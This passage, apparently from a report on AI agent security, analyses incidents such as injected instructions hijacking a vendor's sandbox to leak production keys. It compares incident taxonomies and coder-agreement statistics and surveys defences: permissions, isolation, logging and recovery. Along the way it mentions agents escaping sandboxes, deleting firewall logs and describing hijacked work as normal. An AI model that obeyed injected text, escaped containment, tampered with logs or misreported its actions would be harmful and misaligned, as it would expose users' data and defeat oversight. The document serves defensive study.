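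*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which collects incidents and tries to reproduce them, uses a different rule: when a report names several causes, it chooses the one closest to the agent's decision. For the sandbox, this is probably still the injected instruction. For a malicious skill, the two rules could give different results, because the other rule treats the skill as the decisive cause, but the hidden sentence that the agent obeyed is closer to its decision.

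Before applying either rule, someone has to check whether an agent was responsible. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* cites a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### The same incident under three schemes

The table classifies each part of the GTG-50020 case under the five classes, under OWASP's list for agents and under Microsoft's taxonomy. The Microsoft labels come from the company's original paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025). "Cross-domain prompt injection" is Microsoft's name for indirect injection. "Incorrect permissions" means that an agent can reach data its user can't, and an attacker exploits the difference.

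| Part of the incident | Five classes | OWASP, agents | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions redirect the sandbox | Hijacking | Agent goal hijack | Cross-domain prompt injection |
| The sandbox hands over production keys | Hijacking | Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions |
| The group runs attacks with the stolen keys | Use as an attack tool | No entry | No failure mode |
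| The group repeats its method on about thirty AI companies | Attempted hijacking; use as an attack tool | Agent goal hijack | Cross-domain prompt injection |

This coding involves some guesswork because Anthropic doesn't describe the sandbox in detail. It is based on the assumption that a model inside the sandbox read the instructions as part of material submitted for testing. If the group typed the instructions in directly, Microsoft's label in the first row would be wrong, though the other two would still fit.

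All three schemes classify the start of the incident the same way. OWASP and Microsoft describe the theft more precisely, because both have a name for the mistake of letting a system that handles untrusted material hold powerful credentials. Only the five classes have a label for what the group did with the keys afterwards, but they treat the theft as just another part of the hijacking.

The remaining classes don't apply. Anthropic discusses the case as an attack on the AI supply chain. That fairly describes the group's choice of targets, but the group didn't tamper with any component or service the vendor relied on. People chose the targets, so the attack wasn't undirected, although Anthropic counts it among the most autonomous operations in its report. The group had also carried out large thefts before, so the case is poor evidence that AI gives novices new abilities.

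A single label can also hide how an incident began. OWASP gives the Amazon Q case as an example of tool misuse, which describes what the planted prompt was meant to make the assistant do. But the weakness Amazon had to fix was in its release process. Someone looking for supply chain failures would miss the case if tool misuse were its only label.

### How well coders agree

Two coders independently read the sources for the review by Truong-Le and colleagues before anyone settled their differences. On the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, they chose the same primary class 78.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the review also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this:

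κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had assigned classes at random, using each class as often as they actually did. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to calculate *P*ₑ by multiplying the two coders' shares for each class and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

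The coders agreed on 125 of the 159 attacks, with a kappa of 0.75. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 23 matches, so the coders achieved about 102 of the 136 possible matches beyond chance, or 75%. On a widely used scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, notes that its boundaries are arbitrary.

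Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a second labelling of 72 incidents matched the original labels on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance, was slightly lower for the attacker (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70). Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement on the yes-or-no question of whether there was an attacker, compared with about 21% on the root cause.

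Cohen's kappa assumes that each case belongs to one category. If coders may assign several OWASP entries to one incident, they need an extended version of kappa, such as the one in *Measuring agreement among several raters*.

### What this means for counts

The coders disagreed much more about what counted as an attack than about how to classify one. The kappa of 0.75 covers only attacks that both coders recorded. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct identifiers (45%) appeared in both lists.

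If every unmatched identifier counted as a disagreement, the coders would have agreed on 125 of 367, or 34%. That standard is too strict, because one coder may have split an attack that the other recorded whole, but the result is a reason not to read 78.6% as the reliability of the whole exercise.

Coders who start from the same list don't have this problem. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how interactions between people and agents fail, two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement on the type of failure (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They had revised their definitions in more than sixteen rounds beforehand, so the high agreement reflects those revisions as well as the fixed list.

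The final total of 284 attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues therefore depends partly on how they settled disagreements. Another team could follow the same written rules and get a noticeably different number. The order of the two largest classes is also uncertain. Tool attacks lead prompt injection by 70 to 57, but the coders had chosen different classes for 34 of the 159 attacks they could compare. The conclusion that both classes are larger than goal manipulation, which has only 11 attacks, is much safer.

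The counts of defences are even less reliable. One coder recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. Their agreement on whether a safeguard prevents, detects, contains or repairs an attack was low (kappa = 0.41). The finding that few safeguards repair a compromised system probably holds, since 14 out of 452 is a small share, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) suits compound incidents well because it has separate fields for how an incident started, what part the agent played and what followed, and flags cases where the agent's role is debatable. This extra detail doesn't necessarily make the coding more reliable. The registry reports no agreement statistics for its 451 records, so readers can't tell how consistently its coders filled in those fields.

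The number of incidents depends on the unit counted as much as on how each incident is coded. GTG-50020 is one group in Anthropic's report and perhaps one attack in a catalogue of mechanisms, but a count of targeted organisations would include more than thirty. None of these numbers gives a rate, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic published no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

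### Which label serves which reader

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends the same taxonomy to security staff, who can use it to design test attacks, and to risk managers, who need an overview. A shared vocabulary helps the two groups discuss an incident, but they need different facts about it.

An engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs to know what caused the incident. For the AI vendor, the primary class points to the injected instructions. The record should also list the contributing cause, a test system that held production keys, because removing the keys is easier than making a model immune to injection.

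Someone responding to an attack in progress needs to know what stage it has reached. If the keys have already left the sandbox, revoking them is more urgent than finding the text that caused the leak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides this label into seven steps, from initial access to the attacker's final objective, including persistence and movement into other systems. It presents the steps as an aid to thinking, since attackers may skip or combine them. GTG-50020's campaign against the thirty companies looks like thirty new attempts at initial access rather than movement out from the vendor, so each company would have to check its own systems.

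A regulator mainly needs to know who lost what and whether the loss actually happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that existing taxonomies mostly classify either why an incident occurred or what harm it did, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts both kinds. *The Agent Incident Registry* counts an impact as real only if a real party suffered a consequence. By that test, the vendor's loss of its keys counts as a real impact, but the attempt to reach the unreleased Claude model does not. Each of the thirty companies would need its own entry, and the public account doesn't contain enough information to complete most of them.

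## Limiting the damage: permissions, isolation, detection and recovery

GTG-50020 could use the AI vendor's keys to attack other companies because the keys were in the vendor's test sandbox. Without them there, the same injected instructions would still have hijacked the system, but the group would have gained much less. A compromised agent can damage only what it can reach, whether the cause is a hostile email, a poisoned skill or the agent's own persistence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it brings. Limiting an agent's access also works when nobody recognises the attack, which matters because participants in the competition that CAISI helped analyse hijacked every model at least once.

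An agent can usually reach more than its list of permissions shows. If the office assistant can read a mailbox, and an old message there contains the password to a supplier's website, the assistant can log in to that website too. To find everything an agent can reach, a company has to start with what the agent can open, add whatever the secrets stored there would open, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

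Capable models also gain access they were not granted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises developers to expect agents to do this frequently.

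### Least privilege

To enter a supplier's quote in the budget, the office assistant needs to read that supplier's messages and write to one spreadsheet, but not to send mail or open personnel files. If it has only those two permissions, an injected instruction to forward the employee's correspondence fails even if the model follows it, because the mail server rejects the request. An injected instruction could still quietly change the figure the assistant enters, because any permission that lets it write the right number also lets it write a wrong one.

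Permissions tend to grow, and companies seldom recheck them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical case of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed this access only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments. In another example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Checking permissions for each request would give the company a chance to refuse requests made after the compromise.

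It is harder to decide in advance what an agent will need. An employee who asks the assistant to deal with today's mail hasn't said which files it will need, and traditional access tokens grant broad categories of access. NIST points to newer standards, such as Rich Authorization Requests, that let a program ask for a narrow permission when it needs one, for example to pay a single invoice. But someone still has to judge the request, and a hijacked agent may ask for something that looks reasonable.

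### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

Anyone who holds an API key or an ordinary access token can use it, because neither proves who is calling. An expiry date limits how long a stolen credential works. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the LiteLLM key that leaked in May still worked in October. Keys that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before then. But an hour is still a long time for an automated attack, and expiry doesn't help while the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent will get its next credential as usual.

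Some systems also tie a token to its owner. Under the Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard, the caller has to prove it holds a private key matching the token, so a copied token is useless alone. This could have protected the Salesforce customers whose tokens attackers took from Salesloft, unless the attackers had also found the private key. It wouldn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent has the key and makes the request itself.

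Many employees give an agent their own login. The agent's actions are then recorded under the employee's name, and the company can't shut out the agent without locking out the employee. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that companies should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. With separate identities, a mail server can determine which agent sent a request, but not whether the employee or a hostile email prompted it.

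Businesses can do much of this with existing standards such as OAuth. Consumer services have a harder problem, because an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, particularly if the agent has the customer's password. A white paper edited by South (2025) leaves open how to manage delegated authority and access control for large numbers of highly autonomous agents. Some basic questions are also open, and NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how companies should issue, update and revoke its keys.

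### Sandboxes and network limits

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's network access with a strict allowlist where possible, which blocks every address not on it, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. If a planted instruction got a coding agent to run hostile code, these controls would make it harder for the code to send the developer's passwords to an unknown server.

The three agencies also recommend limits on communication between agents and single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the operator discards after a task. Discarding a machine prevents hostile files on it from carrying over into the next task, but doesn't remove what the agent has left elsewhere. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had put on the internet.

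An allowlist doesn't prevent the misuse of an approved service. An assistant that sends mail must be able to reach the mail server, and a rule that checks only the server's address will allow an email containing a stolen file as well as a reply to a supplier.

Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI's agents escaped one that gave them no direct internet access, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken through a simulated network that experts had hardened. A sandbox that would contain a hijacked office assistant may not contain a strong model that is trying to escape. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise developers to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They advise using AI for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm a critical system.

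The table applies these limits to some of the earlier cases.

| Case | Limit that would have helped | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020 and the AI vendor | No production keys in the test sandbox | The hijacking, and any other data in the sandbox |
| Salesloft Drift | Narrower access to customers' records | Theft of the records that Drift did need |
| Tenet's attack on coding agents | A sandbox without the developer's credentials, and an allowlist | Harmful changes to the code the agent was editing |
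| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A token with limited rights instead of the organisation owner's | The leaked key, which still opened the experimental platform |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Tighter limits on messages between agents and on internet access | Agents able to find flaws in those limits |

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The software developer Simon Willison argued in June 2025 that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". To steal data by indirect injection, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instruction, private data to take and a channel to send it through. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

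The office assistant has all three. The company could take away its ability to send anything outside, so that the employee has to send each reply. The company could also use two agents, one that reads outside mail but no private files and another that reads private files but no outside mail. The rule is attractive because a designer can apply it by checking a list of tools, without estimating how often a model resists injection.

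One objection is that the rule covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or enter a false price. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, widens the third condition to include changing things as well as communicating. Under it, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Willison replied that two can be enough to cause harm, since an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things is dangerous even without access to private data.

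The rule is also hard to apply to a group of agents. If an agent that reads outside mail can write to a memory that another agent uses, a hostile instruction can reach the second agent through it, and the pair has all three properties even though neither agent does alone. Adding a tool server can also supply a missing property without anyone noticing. The rule therefore has to cover everything that shares data, which may be most of a company's systems.

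The most practical objection to the rule is that people want agents with all three properties. An assistant needs to read outside mail, consult private files and send replies to be very useful. The rule is best treated as a warning that an agent with all three properties needs stronger controls, and as a reason not to build one when two are enough.

Companies often rely on human approval for the remaining cases, but Microsoft's red team found it an unreliable safeguard on its own. It works better if people see few requests and each one matters. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo or could do more damage. It also recommends showing approvers a summary based on the tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

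### How far researchers have tested the defences

Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the 452 safeguards in their November 2026 review by what each one does.

| Type | Examples | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Tool allowlists, checks on a component's origin | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detection | Injection detectors, scanners, inspection of tool calls | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Sandboxes, least privilege, human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
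| Correction | Memory clean-up, return to an earlier version | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revocation, notifying those affected | 2 | 0.4% |

Prevention and detection make up 86% of the total. The count of two for recovery depends partly on labeling, since the review mentions audit logs under both detection and recovery, and its two coders disagreed about a safeguard's type in 31% of cases. But even ten recovery safeguards would be only about 2% of the total.

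The review also matched safeguards to the attacks they are meant to stop, which gave 660 pairs. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of these, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means the safeguard dealt with the attack's core mechanism and left it little chance of success under the test conditions. Strong pairs make up 11.5% of those assessed and 4.8% of all pairs.

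The 4.8% is a minimum, because it counts all 382 untested pairs as not offering strong protection. If they all did offer it, the true share would be 62.7% (414 ÷ 660). The evidence in the review can't narrow this range.

11.5% isn't a good estimate for the untested pairs either, because researchers don't choose what to test at random. People who publish a new attack have a reason to pick defences that it beats, and people who publish a defence have the opposite incentive. AgentPoison, for example, tested two defences against its own attack, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated both as limited. Baek and colleagues also found that few studies test defences against attackers who adapt to them, so some of the 32 strong results may not last.

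The ratings also apply to one safeguard at a time, whereas a company can combine several. If a filter and a permission limit each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks succeed. The real figure will probably be higher, because an attacker can look for attacks that get past both. Combining a filter with a permission limit should still work better than combining two filters, because rewording an attack may fool both filters but doesn't give the agent any new permissions.

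### Finding out what happened

Suppose the office assistant has forwarded the employee's mail to a stranger. The mail server's log shows that the assistant sent it, but not why. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of each text that entered the model's context and where it came from, each tool call that followed, the credential the agent used and the result. If these records are linked, the investigator can trace the forwarded mail back to the supplier's message, then trace everything else the assistant did after reading that message, including anything it saved to memory.

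According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who gave it authority. Such logs would show who was responsible for the agent, but in a hijacking the company also needs to know which text the agent followed.

A compromised agent may be able to tamper with the evidence of what it did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance with other agencies recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any log deletion. This would have stopped the hypothetical patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider. The guidance also recommends separate monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system's own records, because a hijacked agent may describe its work as normal.

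Agents produce a great deal of repetitive text, which makes the important lines in detailed logs hard to find. The logs also contain whatever the agent read, including private mail, and NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in log files. An attacker who gets into the logs might therefore gain more than one who hijacks the agent, so the logs need access limits too.

Good records don't help if nobody understands them, which is part of the reason OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the breach at Hugging Face. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, and then practise their response. They also recommend recording near-misses, in which no incident occurred but one was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages in May, weeks before the attack, and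 a system for recording near-misses should pass on that kind of warning.

### Recovering from a compromise

Companies have to do much of the work of recovery before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises them to list every key, account and delegated permission an agent has and map where its data goes. They should also decide which parts they can isolate without stopping the business, and assess the consequences of doing nothing.

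An attacker who has copied an agent's credentials can keep using them after the agent is stopped. The company therefore has to revoke every key the agent could read, including any in mailboxes and files, as well as those it was meant to use. An up-to-date list of these keys makes the job quicker, and giving each agent separate keys lets the company revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

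NIST, NSA and CISA list collecting evidence as a step before shutdown. Discarding a single-use machine could destroy the only record of what the agent did, but a thief can keep using stolen keys while investigators copy files. Sending logs to a separate system as the agent works largely avoids the choice between preserving evidence and acting quickly.

The next step is to clean the agent's stored data. If the company can't trace every copy of a false memory, it can restore a version of the memory from before the hostile text arrived, but it loses the legitimate memories saved since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping earlier versions for this purpose.

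Restoring the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Nobody can take back a stolen file, and a payment may be impossible to recover. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST asked how much progress developers had made on ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. A company can make some actions reversible, for example by holding payments for an hour or moving deleted files to an archive. NIST, NSA and CISA advise checking and strengthening the controls that contain the agent before restarting it.

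The company also has to tell the people affected. The last three practices listed by the three agencies are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. In July, Hugging Face could have reported the attack on it through such a channel if it had known whose agents were responsible.

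Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim depends on the agent's operator to recognise the agent as its own and choose to get in touch.

Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware or stolen data, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework that separates the responsibilities of AI providers from those of their customers. The division matters because a customer can revoke its own keys and clean its agent's memory, but usually can't inspect the model.

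### Official guidance and standards

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance of 1 May 2026, written by six agencies, gives the most cautious official advice. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends starting with little access and expanding it gradually as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. Many coding agents already run with all of a developer's privileges, which is far more access than the guidance recommends. The advice is reasonable, given how few defences have strong test results.

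On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST wrote "AI" earlier in the year.

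The document also gives undirected attacks an official definition, which they lacked in most published classifications. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because an attacker instructed those. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The attack on Hugging Face was both kinds of incident. The definition is wider than the class of undirected attacks, because an agent that made an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything might cause only a control incident.

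NIST's standards work is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's recent actions, including an AI Agent Standards Initiative, show growing federal attention to interoperability, identity and security controls for agents. Public consultations ran into April 2026. The separate identity project has since produced two posts, *Back to the Future* and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) presented possible changes to NIST's general guide to incident response, first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025.

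On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that has the same title as the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues but focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them. The public can comment until 18 December. Companies already deploying agents have plenty of advice to follow, but much of NIST's work on agents still consists of drafts and open questions.

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert emailed to subscribers on 1 December, CISA reports that it has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agents. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA finds that these agents let attackers work faster and reach more targets, without changing their techniques or the vulnerabilities they look for.

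Its advice is therefore familiar: putting fewer systems on the internet, installing updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing and applying least privilege. Defenders can restrict the accounts that an attacker's agent might steal, even though they can't restrict the agent directly.
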